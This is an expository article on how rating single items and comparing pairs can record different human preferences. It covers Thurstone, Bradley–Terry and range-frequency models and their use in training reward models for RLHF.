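# Whether pairwise comparison changes the preferences that human judgement records

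## Rating one item and comparing two

People who collect human judgements of quality usually use one of two methods. In a single-item rating, the judge scores one item on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two items together and says which is better. The two methods sometimes rank the same items differently. Psychologists have studied such discrepancies since the late 1960s, using materials such as gambles, job candidates and consumer goods. The discrepancies now also matter in practice, because developers train AI chatbots partly on human judgements of their answers, and most of those judgements are pairwise.

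Suppose an annotator (a person who judges AI responses for a developer) reads a chatbot's short, friendly answer to a question about mortgages and rates it 6 out of 7. Three days later, she reads a longer, drier answer to the same question and gives it a 5. A week after that, she sees both answers side by side, has to pick the better one, and chooses the longer answer, which she had rated lower.

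There are several ordinary explanations. She may have marked more strictly on Thursday than on Monday. Seeing both answers together may have helped her notice that the friendly one leaves out a fee. Or she may have had almost no preference and would have chosen the other answer on another afternoon. Anyone who wants to use her judgements needs to know which explanation is right, but two scores and one choice don't provide enough information to tell.

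### From judgements to training data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such answers to train language models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the method for statisticians in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a language model that has already learned to follow instructions. They sample two or more responses from it to the same prompt, and annotators compare them. The developers then fit a reward model, which gives each response to a prompt a single score, so that the responses people preferred tend to score higher. They usually relate scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that A beats B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score well with the reward model, while a penalty keeps it from drifting far from the starting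 model.

Developers could fit a reward model to ratings instead, and some have tried. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats the choice between rankings and ratings as the largest decision in collecting this kind of data, and reports that developers commonly train on rankings. In many interfaces, annotators also mark how much better one response is, on a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", or on an eight-point scale with no tie. The resulting number compares the two responses rather than rating either one alone, and developers often reduce it to a win or loss before training. Many newer teams skip human comparisons and use comparisons made by AI models.

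### Why developers ask for comparisons

The best-founded reason for comparing items is that a comparison needs no shared scale. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, point out that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different evaluators. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, raise the same concern about averages. If one expert rarely scores above 3 and another rarely scores below it, an item's mean score depends on who scored it as well as on its quality. A judge who says only that A beats B doesn't have to decide what a 4 means. But the judge's answer doesn't show how good either item is, and the winner may only be less wrong than the other. Adding ten points to every response's score leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons can identify only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues note.

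Comparisons are also reputed to be easier than ratings, but the usual argument for this contrasts comparing with writing. Liu and colleagues say that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, and Lambert says much the same. That is surely right, but rating doesn't require anyone to write a response either. Some evidence suggests that rating is easier than comparing. Goldberger and Rudi, drawing on earlier empirical work, treat ratings as potentially cheaper and easier. Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002), in *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*, found that people rated single options quickly and thought the task easy, though choosing among three options seemed more realistic to them and they felt more confident about it.

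In a study by Zhao and colleagues, experts agreed with each other more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Fifteen experts, five for each category of painting, judged 150 Chinese paintings on five aesthetic dimensions, once with scores from 1 to 5 and once in pairs. The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured agreement between the experts with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the ratings. The comparisons took more effort, since on each dimension an expert saw a painting in about 24 pairs but scored it only once. Agreement was still higher for the comparisons when the researchers evened out the number of judgements.

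Comparisons produced more agreement here, but it is harder to say whether they produced a more accurate order. If seeing two paintings together draws every expert's attention to the same feature, agreement goes up even if that feature doesn't deserve the attention.

### Viewing mode and response scale

The annotator in the example went from seeing one answer to seeing two, and from giving a number to making a choice. Either change could have caused the flip. The psychologists Goldstein and Einhorn distinguished the two changes in 1987, and *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) based its review of the field on that distinction.

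The viewing mode is whether the judge sees the items together or alone. Joint evaluation means judging items while they are side by side, whatever form the answer takes. Separate evaluation means judging an item with no other item in view. The response scale is the form of the answer: a choice, a score, a price. (The vocabulary in this literature is a trap. Goldstein and Einhorn's own name for the viewing mode was "response method".)

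| | The answer is a score or a price | The answer is a choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Items seen together** | Two responses on one screen, a score from 1 to 7 for each | Two responses on one screen, a click on the better one |
| **Items seen alone** | One response on the screen, a score from 1 to 7 | One response on the screen, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down |

People tend to forget that items can be seen together but scored separately. This design is useful for research because a researcher can compare it with ordinary single-item rating and change only whether people see the items together. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new; the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both and priced each, while others saw and priced only one. Everybody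 answered in dollars, so a change of response scale could not explain why the two conditions ordered the dictionaries differently.

A person who sees only one item can still make a choice by accepting or rejecting it, like the home buyer in an example from Hsee and colleagues who decides on each house as it comes on the market. In *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, Schmeltzer, Caverni and Warglien (2004) showed people gambles either singly or in pairs and, in each case, asked for either a choice or a minimum selling price. They found that preferences depended on whether people saw one gamble or two, whichever type of response they gave.

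Hsee and colleagues describe judging items alone and judging them together as a continuum, since a judge who sees items one at a time may remember the previous one and compare. By that standard, the annotator's Thursday rating already involved a little joint evaluation.

### Three ways a format can change the record

A format can add or remove random error, change how people turn the same opinion into an answer, or change the opinion itself. These effects produce different patterns in the data, but the patterns overlap, which can make the effects hard to tell apart.

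Take random error first. Suppose that a share *p* of annotators really prefers response A to response B, and that a given format makes any annotator report the wrong one with probability *e*. The share who report A is then

*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = ½ + (*p* − ½)(1 − 2*e*).

As long as *e* is below one half, error moves the reported share towards 50% but never past it. Annotators would also contradict themselves when asked the same question twice in the same format, and enough answers would reveal the order the majority prefers.

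Random disagreements between two formats run equally often in both directions only if the formats are equally noisy or opinion is evenly split. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer A, and errors are independent, with a rate of 5% for comparisons and 25% for ratings. About 20% of annotators would then choose A but rate B higher, and only about 8% would do the opposite, even though nobody's preference had changed.

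*Task Sensitivity and Noise* (2023) reports simulations and experiments in which more people preferred the better option when they chose between options than when they rated them. It attributes this to choices being more sensitive to differences in value and ratings sometimes being noisier. *Noise and bias in eliciting preferences* covers pairwise choice and three ways of eliciting prices in decisions under risk, and observes that the noise in such methods is less well known than their bias.

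For the other two kinds of change it helps to split a judgement into steps, as Mellers, Ordóñez and Birnbaum (1992), in *A Change-of-Process Theory for Contextual Effects and Preference Reversals*, do. The judge puts a subjective value on each feature of an item, combines those values into an overall impression, and converts the impression into a response. A format that acts only on the conversion leaves the opinion alone. If the conversion is the same for every item, and better impressions always get higher answers, the scores may bunch up or shift but the order survives. (Ties are an exception of sorts: a coarse scale can give two slightly different responses the same 5.)

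The order can change if the conversion differs from item to item, as it did for the annotator who marked strictly on Thursday. Goldstein and Einhorn proposed a general account of this kind, called expression theory. *Expression Theory and the measurement of apparently labile values* explains how a person with stable preferences can choose A over B and still rate B as more attractive. If the theory is right, undoing the supposed conversion should make the answers from different formats agree. Mellers and colleagues found that their data on gambles did not fit the theory.

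Converting values into a rating or a choice can still introduce errors. Huber and colleagues isolated this step by giving 80 business students somebody else's values to apply, so the students had no opinions of their own to revise. Bars on a screen showed how much a travel company cared about the price, slopes and snow of a ski trip, and the students earned more money the closer their answers came to those values. Their answers still differed systematically from the values shown. Both ratings and choices gave too much weight to bad features, and the effect was stronger in choices.

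A change of opinion means that the annotator's overall impression of the items differs between the two formats. Mellers and colleagues concluded that this happened with their gambles, in the step where people combine the chance and the prize into one impression. Under certain conditions, people who rated a gamble's attractiveness seemed to add the value of the chance and the value of the prize, whereas people who stated a price seemed to multiply them. If gamble A has values of 0.9 for its chance and 0.2 for its prize, and gamble B has 0.5 for each, adding puts A ahead by 1.1 to 1.0, but multiplying puts B ahead by 0.25 to 0.18.

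Such a change would probably appear as a reversal that most people make in the same direction, that moves the share preferring one item across 50%, and that persists with more data. If the reversal also appears when the response scale stays fixed, as it did with the dictionaries, conversion becomes a less likely explanation. It is still possible, because a person who sees a single item may fit the scale to that item, so that a 6 means "good, for a short answer". People probably do this less with prices than with scores, because they already know what money buys.

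### Procedure invariance

Taking one of these answers as *the* preference assumes procedure invariance. *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 2006) defines this as the requirement that strategically equivalent methods of elicitation yield the same preference order. Someone who prefers A to B should set a higher minimum selling price for A and, by the same logic, give A the higher rating. The requirement concerns only order, so an annotator who rates everything one point lower this month does not violate it.

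Procedure invariance also allows surrounding items to affect judgements. *The Role of Task and Context in Preference Measurement* describes studies of apartments that varied in rent and distance from campus. The order of the same two apartments reversed between choices and attractiveness ratings, even when the range of apartments stayed the same. It also reversed when the range changed but the task didn't. Only the reversal between tasks violates procedure invariance. The reversal between ranges is a context effect, a change in the judgement of an item caused by other items.

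Rating and comparing may not be "equivalent" procedures, because a second answer can teach the annotator something, such as the existence of the missing fee. Her rating and her comparison then rest on different information, so a reversal between them would not show that she was confused. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, argues that the experiments raise a more basic problem, because if different procedures produce different orders, it is unclear how to define a preference and in what sense it exists.

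According to Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, the standard RLHF pipeline also assumes that each annotator has a preference about the responses, that the task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. They propose testing whether an answer reflects a real preference by asking the question in equivalent ways and checking whether the answers match. They think many tasks would plausibly pass, particularly those where one response is clearly better. They are more doubtful about judgements of political neutrality, harmfulness or emotional support, where an annotator may have no settled view for either a rating or a comparison to record.

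## How comparisons are turned into scores

Developers infer a reward model's scores from choices that contain no numbers. The usual methods go back to a model from 1927, which allows judges' impressions of an item to vary but requires them to vary around a stable centre.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Someone who compares the same two samples of handwriting on several occasions won't always prefer the same one. The psychologist Louis Thurstone explained this in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) by supposing that the impression each sample makes fluctuates, and that the judge picks whichever sample makes the higher impression at the time. The centre of an item's impressions is its scale value, and their spread reflects how ambiguous the item is.

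Write μ_A and μ_B for the scale values, σ_A and σ_B for the standard deviations of the impressions, and ρ for the correlation between the two impressions in the same judgement. If the impressions are normally distributed, their difference is normal too, with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

The judge prefers A whenever the difference is above zero, so

P(A beats B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B) ),

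where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Researchers use the formula in reverse. They observe that 84% of judgements favour A, look up the z that gives 84%, and conclude that the scale values lie about one standard deviation of the difference apart.

Thurstone called the scale an artificial construct and treated the normal curve as part of its definition. The definition can still be tested, because a single spacing of the items has to make the impressions of every item normally distributed. He suggested trying other curves to see whether they fitted better.

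In its full form the law has too many unknowns. If every pair has its own correlation, there are always more quantities to estimate than observed proportions. With one correlation for all pairs, the smallest workable set is five items, which yield ten proportions for nine unknowns. Thurstone therefore described a series of simpler cases. The simplest, Case V, assumes that all items have the same spread and that the correlation is zero. (Equal correlations would do as well, as Tsukida and Gupta (2011) note in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*.) Taking the standard deviation of the difference as the unit of the scale leaves

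P(A beats B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B).

Case V became the most popular version, although Thurstone recommended it only for "rather coarse scaling" and warned against assuming equal spreads without an experimental test.

### What the correlation does

Suppose that two items each have a spread of 1 and that their scale values are 1 apart. The share of judgements that favour the better item then depends on the correlation:

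| Correlation between the impressions | Share choosing the better item |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 72% |
| 0 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.8 | 94% |

When a judge's impressions of two items rise and fall together, the fluctuations largely cancel in the difference, and the judge makes fewer errors. Thurstone gave the example of a generous mood, which improves the judge's impression of both samples of handwriting. He also described the opposite effect, in which one unusually fine sample makes the other look worse and the correlation becomes negative. He expected this contrast to be slight for complex items such as handwriting, so he thought it was safe to set the correlation to zero. He stated that this assumes the excellence a judge sees in one sample has no influence on the excellence seen in the other.

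Similar items can also produce correlated impressions. If two chatbot answers share most of their text, an annotator's impression of the shared part on a given day applies to both. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes a 1969 experiment in which the psychologists Tversky and Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates chose it 85% of the time over the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the one with a different shape.

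Case V can't reproduce this if the scale value is area, because it always gives the same percentage for the same gap. The full law can account for both figures if impressions are uncorrelated for the dissimilar pair and have a correlation of about 0.82 for the similar pair. A lopsided vote can therefore come from a large difference in quality or from two items that are easy to compare.

### The Bradley–Terry model and Luce's axiom

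Ernst Zermelo devised the Bradley–Terry model in the 1920s to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength π and sets

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B).

An item three times as strong as its partner wins three times out of four. With *s* = log π as the score, the same model becomes

P(A beats B) = *L*(*s*_A − *s*_B), where *L*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

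*L* is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve much like Φ but with fatter tails. Both models therefore apply an S-shaped curve to the difference between two scores. They also share a psychological account of judgement, because the Bradley–Terry formula follows from Thurstone's model if the impressions have independent, skewed double-exponential distributions of equal spread instead of normal ones.

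The models hardly differ in practice. Suppose A beats B in 76% of judgements and B beats C in 69%. Each model converts these percentages into gaps between scores, then adds the gaps to predict how often A would beat C.

| | Case V | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between A and B, from 76% | 0.706 | 1.153 |
| Gap between B and C, from 69% | 0.496 | 0.800 |
| Gap between A and C, by addition | 1.202 | 1.953 |
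| Predicted share for A over C | 88.5% | 87.6% |

The gaps are in different units, so only the last row is comparable across the columns. Under Bradley–Terry, A's odds against C can be found directly by multiplying A's odds against B by B's odds against C. These are 0.76/0.24, or 3.17, and 0.69/0.31, or 2.23, which gives odds of 7.05, or 87.6%. Telling 87.6% from 88.5% would take several thousand judgements of A against C.

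The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same formula in 1959 without assuming that impressions fluctuate. His choice axiom covers choices from sets of any size. If people choose A from a set of three 50% of the time, and B and C 25% each, then they should still choose A over B two to one when C is removed. The odds between two items don't depend on what else is on offer, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) sets out the proof that the axiom holds exactly when every item has a strength and people choose items in proportion to their strengths. For sets of two items, that rule is the Bradley–Terry model.

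However, pairwise data alone can't establish the axiom. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that other distributions of impressions give exactly the same predictions for pairs as the double-exponential. Their predictions differ once people choose among three items, where only the double-exponential satisfies the axiom. Bradley–Terry scores could therefore fit a dataset of comparisons perfectly and still fail to predict what the same people would choose from a larger set.

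### The loss that trains a reward model

Write *r*(*x*, *y*) for the reward model's score for response *y* to prompt *x*. For each comparison in the training data, the Bradley–Terry loss is

−log *L*( *r*(*x*, winner) − *r*(*x*, loser) ).

If the model scores the two responses equally, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the winner is 2 points ahead and rises to 2.13 when the winner is 2 points behind. Training raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the loser winning. That probability is 50% when the scores are tied, 12% when the winner is 2 points ahead, and 88% when it is 2 points behind. If many annotators judged one pair and split 76 to 24, the average loss would be lowest when the majority's choice scored 1.153 points higher, as in the table above.

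Annotators rarely judge the same pair many times. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts reward modelling with the public "arenas" that rank whole chatbots. One arena collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model, while a response in a reward model's training data typically appears in only one.

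A single comparison is not enough to determine a score. If A won its only comparison with B, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017) explain in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* that small experiments have the same problem whenever judges are unanimous. They address it by adding a prior assumption that gaps are moderate. Other researchers change a unanimous count by half a vote.

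Reward models compute each response's score from features of its text instead of estimating it separately, so the score depends partly on judgements of other responses with similar features. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, the score is a weighted sum of features, and fitting the weights amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the winner's features and the loser's.

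Sun and colleagues argue that developers don't need the exact Bradley–Terry probabilities. To pick the best of several responses, a reward model only has to rank them correctly, and an ordinary classifier trained to tell winners from losers can do that too. But the classifier also gives each response a single score that doesn't depend on which response it is compared with.

### Scores without a zero

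Both formulas contain only the difference between two scores, so the analyst has to choose a zero, usually by setting one item's score to 0 or making all the scores sum to 0. Scores from two separate studies of drinks therefore can't share a scale unless at least one drink appears in both, as Cattelan (2012) points out in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*.

This matters for reward models because developers usually compare only responses to the same prompt. Such data doesn't link the scores for one prompt to those for another. Adding 5 to the score of every response to prompts about mortgages, but not to prompts about poetry, would leave the loss unchanged. Sun and colleagues also experimented with comparisons across prompts, which could link the scores.

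The unit is also arbitrary, because both models measure gaps against the variability of the judgements. If annotators become more careless, their votes move towards 50–50 and the fitted gaps shrink, even if their opinions of the responses haven't changed. It therefore makes little sense to compare a gap of 1.2 in fitted scores with a gap of 1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Researchers can more safely compare how the two formats rank the items.

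### One score for every partner

Case V and Bradley–Terry both assume that an item has the same score whatever it is compared with. An analyst can therefore add the gap between A and B to the gap between B and C. The assumption rules out cycles, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. It also rules out most ways a score could vary with the paired item, including decoy effects, where a third option changes the choice between two others.

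Three items are enough for a test. The researcher collects many judgements of A against B and of B against C, then checks the direct comparison of A with C. Several conditions, which differ in strictness, all go by the name of stochastic transitivity. With the figures of 76% and 69% from before, they require the following:

| Condition | Share for A over C |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 50% |
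| Moderate stochastic transitivity | more than 69%, the smaller of the two shares |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 76%, the larger of the two shares |
| Bradley–Terry | 87.6% |
| Case V | 88.5% |

A cycle violates the weak condition. Finding one takes repeated judgements, because a single judge can produce a cycle by chance. If Bradley–Terry were exactly right for these three items and each annotator judged each pair once, with independent errors, about 13% of annotators would give cyclic answers. The model also predicts that half of them would cycle in one direction and half in the other.

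*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the share of film triples on which AI models' preferences form a cycle. To allow for chance, it compares this share with two simulated benchmarks, one with coin-toss answers and one with answers drawn from the fitted Bradley–Terry model. It also checks how well the fitted scores predict answers on pairs left out of the fitting. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) presents a formal test of the weak condition.

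*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that real cycles can arise when different qualities decide different comparisons. They can also arise from pooling people who disagree. If a third of annotators rank the items A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one, though every annotator's ranking is consistent. Thurstone anticipated trouble with groups "split in some curious way" over particular elements of the items. Testing each annotator separately, with repeated judgements, would distinguish the two explanations.

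*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example of preferences that no single set of scores can fit. Among its four imaginary responses, b beats d 98% of the time, d beats c 94% of the time, and c beats b 64% of the time.

The strong condition fails much more often than the weak one. The two rectangles of equal area split the votes evenly, so under the strong condition the larger one should have beaten both at least 85% of the time, but it didn't. In an older example retold by He and Natenzon, a child can't choose between a bicycle and a pony. The child would certainly take a bicycle with a bell over the same bicycle without one. If strong transitivity held, the child would also certainly take the bicycle with the bell over the pony, but the child still hesitates.

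Neither example shows that an item's score changes with its partner. He and Natenzon prove that choices satisfy moderate transitivity exactly when a model of the form

P(A beats B) = *F*( (*u*_A − *u*_B) / *d*(A, B) )

can reproduce them. Here *u* is a fixed score for each item, *d* measures how different the two items are, and *F* is an increasing curve like Φ. Thurstone's law with correlations has this form, provided no two impressions are perfectly correlated. Data that fail the strong condition but pass the moderate one may therefore come from fixed scores together with pairs that vary in how hard they are to judge.

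*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations of strong transitivity in every combination of language model and dataset it tested, and concluded that no single order with independent, identically distributed noise could explain them. This does not rule out a single order with other kinds of noise. If similar items are easier for a model to compare, it could violate strong transitivity while keeping one score per item. The result is also weak evidence of how often human annotators would violate it, because it concerns the preferences of AI models.

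If each option has a single score, the gap between A and C should equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Checking this is the most demanding test, and Cattelan reprints suitable data from 303 Viennese economics students who chose between six universities for a semester abroad. Counting each "no preference" as half a vote for either side, London beat Paris with 65.7% and Paris beat Milan with 64.6%. From these two results, Bradley–Terry predicts 77.8% for London over Milan and Case V predicts 78.2%. The students gave London 77.2%.

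The fit looks worse for another three universities in the same data. St. Gallen beat Barcelona with 51.7% and Barcelona beat Milan with 54.6%, so Bradley–Terry predicts 56.3% for St. Gallen over Milan. The actual share was 50.8%, which fails even the moderate condition. But if the answers are treated as independent, the discrepancy is only about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. Detecting failures of transitivity in close contests takes a great many judgements.

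A summary measure of fit cannot replace these tests. In the documentation of a program for Thurstone scaling, Revelle discusses 100 random rankings. The fit is almost perfect even though the data are meaningless, because random rankings split the votes on every pair about evenly, and a model with nearly equal scores predicts an even split.

### What a perfect fit leaves open

If a set of comparisons passes every test, then when the annotators see responses in pairs, they behave as if each response had one score. They may still use different scores when they see responses one at a time.

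In a hypothetical example, three responses differ in friendliness and completeness. Annotators give completeness three times as much weight as friendliness when they compare responses, but reverse those weights when they rate a single response.

| Response | Friendliness | Completeness | Score in pairs | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 13 | 7 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 11 | 9 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 10 | 14 |

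Under Bradley–Terry, A beats B 88% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and A beats C 95% of the time. There are no cycles, strong transitivity holds, and the gaps add up exactly, but the ratings put the responses in the opposite order. These tests can't detect the shift in weights because it is the same for every pair.

Some effects of the partner can escape the tests as well. Suppose that each response lowers the annotator's opinion of whatever stands next to it by a fixed amount, perhaps because its precise figures make other answers look vague. Write *u* for the quality that an annotator would see in a response on its own and *h* for the harm it does to its partner. Side by side, A makes an impression of *u*_A − *h*_B and B makes an impression of *u*_B − *h*_A. The difference between them is

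(*u*_A + *h*_A) − (*u*_B + *h*_B).

This is again a difference between two fixed scores, so the model fits perfectly. But each score now includes credit for making the other response look worse, so a response with a large *h* can rank first in the comparisons even if annotators would not rate it highest when judging each response alone. More comparisons of the same kind would only estimate *u* + *h* more precisely. Separating *u* from *h* requires judgements of each response alone.

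## How surrounding items shift a single rating

An annotator who rates a response on its own is still influenced by other responses, because she decides what deserves a 5 partly by thinking of responses she has already seen. The best-tested account of how people do this is range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci published in 1965. Parducci wanted to understand happiness, but Birnbaum and Rouvere (2023) note in *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* that most tests of the theory have used simple physical stimuli, because people bring fewer expectations to them.

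### A compromise between range and rank

According to Parducci, people who use a rating scale do two things at once. They divide the distance between the worst and best items they have seen into equal steps, one for each point on the scale. They also try to use all the points about equally often, which pushes ratings apart wherever many items crowd together. The judgement, *J*, is a compromise:

*J* = *wR* + (1 − *w*)*F*.

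*R* is the item's place in the range, from 0 for the lowest item seen to 1 for the highest. *F* is its rank, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the third-lowest of six items has *F* = (3 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 0.4. The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1, and Birnbaum and Rouvere cite a summary of studies that puts it at about 0.5. A linear step then turns *J* into a rating, which is 1 + 6*J* on a scale from 1 to 7.

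Take two annotators who agree completely about quality, measured here from 0 to 100. One has a queue of mostly weak responses, with qualities of 0, 10, 20, 30, 50 and 100. The other has mostly strong ones, with qualities of 0, 50, 70, 80, 90 and 100. With *w* = 0.5, the theory predicts these ratings:

| Queue | Quality of the response | *R* | *F* | *J* | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly weak | 50 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 4.9 |
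| Mostly strong | 50 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 3.1 |
| Mostly strong | 70 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 4.3 |

The response with a quality of 50 in the weak queue gets a higher score than the response with a quality of 70 in the strong queue, although neither annotator has made a mistake. Either annotator would choose the higher-quality response if she saw the two together.

Within a single queue, a better response always gets a higher *J*, whatever the weight, because *R* and *F* both rise with quality. A worse response can outscore a better one only when someone pools scores from different queues.

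Subtracting each annotator's average rating, a natural way to correct for strictness or leniency, makes the reversal worse. The average is 3.55 in the weak queue and 4.45 in the strong one, so the 50 is now 1.35 points above its annotator's average and the 70 is 0.15 below. The weak queue's average is low because its responses are weak, but the correction adjusts for it as if the annotator were strict.

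One extreme item can also lower the ratings of the others, through *R*. If the best response in the weak queue had a quality of 200 instead of 100, the 50 would still rank fifth from the bottom out of six, but its *R* would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and its rating from 4.9 to 4.15. The ratings would also bunch together, with the gap between the 30 and the 50 shrinking from 1.2 points to 0.9. But the 50 keeps its *F* of 0.8 however good the best response is, so its rating can't fall below 3.4.

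### Average, rank and range

Parducci's theory was a reply to Harry Helson, who had proposed adaptation-level theory in 1947. Helson supposed that people combine everything relevant they have encountered, including things remembered from long ago, into one weighted average, the adaptation level. They then call an item average when it matches that level and judge other items by their distance from it. In 1963 the psychologists Rethlingshafer and Hinckley asked people at what age an adult is neither young nor old. Children of about 10 put it at 36 on average, students at 41, and people in their seventies at 49. The researchers could fit these answers by including the judges' own ages in the weighted average.

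In Parducci's theory, people's ratings depend on the whole distribution of items, not just its average. Researchers can test this by giving people sets of items that bunch in different places. If only the average matters, changing the set should raise or lower all the ratings together, but if rank matters too, ratings should climb fastest where the items are densest. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum ran such a test in 1974, asking people to judge the size of numerals in nine distributions. The distribution had large effects on the judgements, which fitted Parducci's range-frequency theory and contradicted even generalised versions of Helson's theory.

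Newer theories have reopened the question, particularly for satisfaction with pay. Decision by sampling, which Stewart and colleagues proposed in 2006, keeps rank but drops range. It holds that people draw a sample of values from memory and judge a value only by its rank in that sample. *Does Wage Rank Affect Employees’ Well-being?* supports a role for rank with an experiment and data on 16,000 British employees, whose satisfaction depended on where their pay ranked within a comparison group. In 2021, Putnam-Farr and Morewedge proposed instead an ensemble theory, in which people remember a group's average and its two ends but are insensitive to rank. They had tested for an effect of rank and found no statistically significant one. Birnbaum and Rouvere objected that the study wasn't designed to detect such an effect, and ran two experiments themselves.

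In their first experiment, 325 volunteers from Reddit and Twitter imagined finding a list of what 22 equally qualified colleagues earned. They rated, from 1 to 7, how happy they would be with each salary. The two versions of the list both ran from $40,000 to $52,000 and had seven salaries in common, but the other 15 were concentrated in different parts of the range.

A salary of $46,000 is exactly halfway up the range in both lists, but it ranks ninth from the bottom in one and 14th in the other. With equal weights, range-frequency theory predicts ratings of 3.6 and 4.4. The list where $46,000 ranks 14th also has the higher average, $46,400 against $45,700, so theories based on the average don't predict a higher rating there. Participants still rated it significantly higher in that list. When Birnbaum and Rouvere plotted ratings against salaries, the curves for the two lists crossed twice,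 near $44,000 and $48,000, as range-frequency theory predicts.

These results leave out 104 people with unusual answers, nearly a third of the sample. More than half of those excluded gave every salary the same rating. 64 came from one condition and 40 from the other, which weakens the random assignment. Still, the exclusions seem unlikely to have made the curves cross twice in the predicted places.

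In the second experiment, thirteen salaries between $42,000 and $50,000 kept the same ranks across four lists with different ranges. The lowest salary in a list was $26,000 or $40,000, and the highest was $52,000 or $70,000. The equal-weight formula predicts a rating of 4.8 for $46,000 in the list from $26,000 to $52,000, and 3.1 in the list from $40,000 to $70,000. Ratings from the 500 people in the main analysis followed the predicted pattern, but differed less between lists than predicted. A higher top salary lowered the ratings even of salaries below the average. Under ensemble theory, it could do this only by changing the average.

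Birnbaum and Rouvere compared six theories with the two results:

| Theory | How people place an item among the others | Explains the double crossing | Explains the effect of the ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation-level | Distance from the average | No | No |
| Correlation–regression | Distance from the average, in standard deviations | No | Yes |
| Inferred distribution | Rank in a normal curve inferred from the average and the ends | No | Yes |
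| Ensemble | Distance from the average, relative to the end on the same side | No | Partly |
| Decision by sampling | Rank | Yes | No |
| Range-frequency | Rank and place between the two ends | Yes | Yes |

The conclusion about decision by sampling applies to its original form. Later versions add range effects, but Birnbaum and Rouvere point out that these versions don't specify what happens when an experimenter moves the ends of the range.

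### The context people bring with them

An annotator's first rating of the day also has a context, because she remembers earlier responses. In the first salary experiment, full-time workers who earned more than $52,000 rated the listed salaries lower than people who earned less. Birnbaum and Rouvere used range-frequency theory to estimate the distribution of salaries each income group had in mind. It ran from about $27,000 to $58,000 for people earning under $40,000, and from about $39,000 to $69,000 for those earning $85,000 or more. These endpoints depend on an assumed shape for the distribution, and the researchers advise caution about using the model outside the range of salaries they tested.

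The item itself can bring a context to mind. In 1999 Birnbaum asked one group of people to rate how large the number 9 is and another group to rate how large 221 is. On average, 9 got the higher rating, though no one who saw the two numbers together would call it the larger. He suggested that 9 makes people think of single-digit numbers, among which it is large, and 221 of three-digit numbers, among which it is small. If the same happens with chatbot answers, an annotator might rate a short reply against other short replies and an essay against other essays, and the two scores would not be comparable.

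Context effects may persist even when each person makes only one judgement, a common precaution that the psychologist E. C. Poulton recommended in the 1970s. Mellers and Birnbaum (1982), in *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment*, objected that if each person judges a different item, each item may have its own context, and the experiment cannot detect it. Context effects also occur in absolute magnitude estimation, in which people assign numbers without a reference item. Foley, Cross and O'Reilly (1990), in *Pervasiveness and magnitude of context effects*, tested the claim that this method minimises them and found that the items people judged first still influenced their later judgements.

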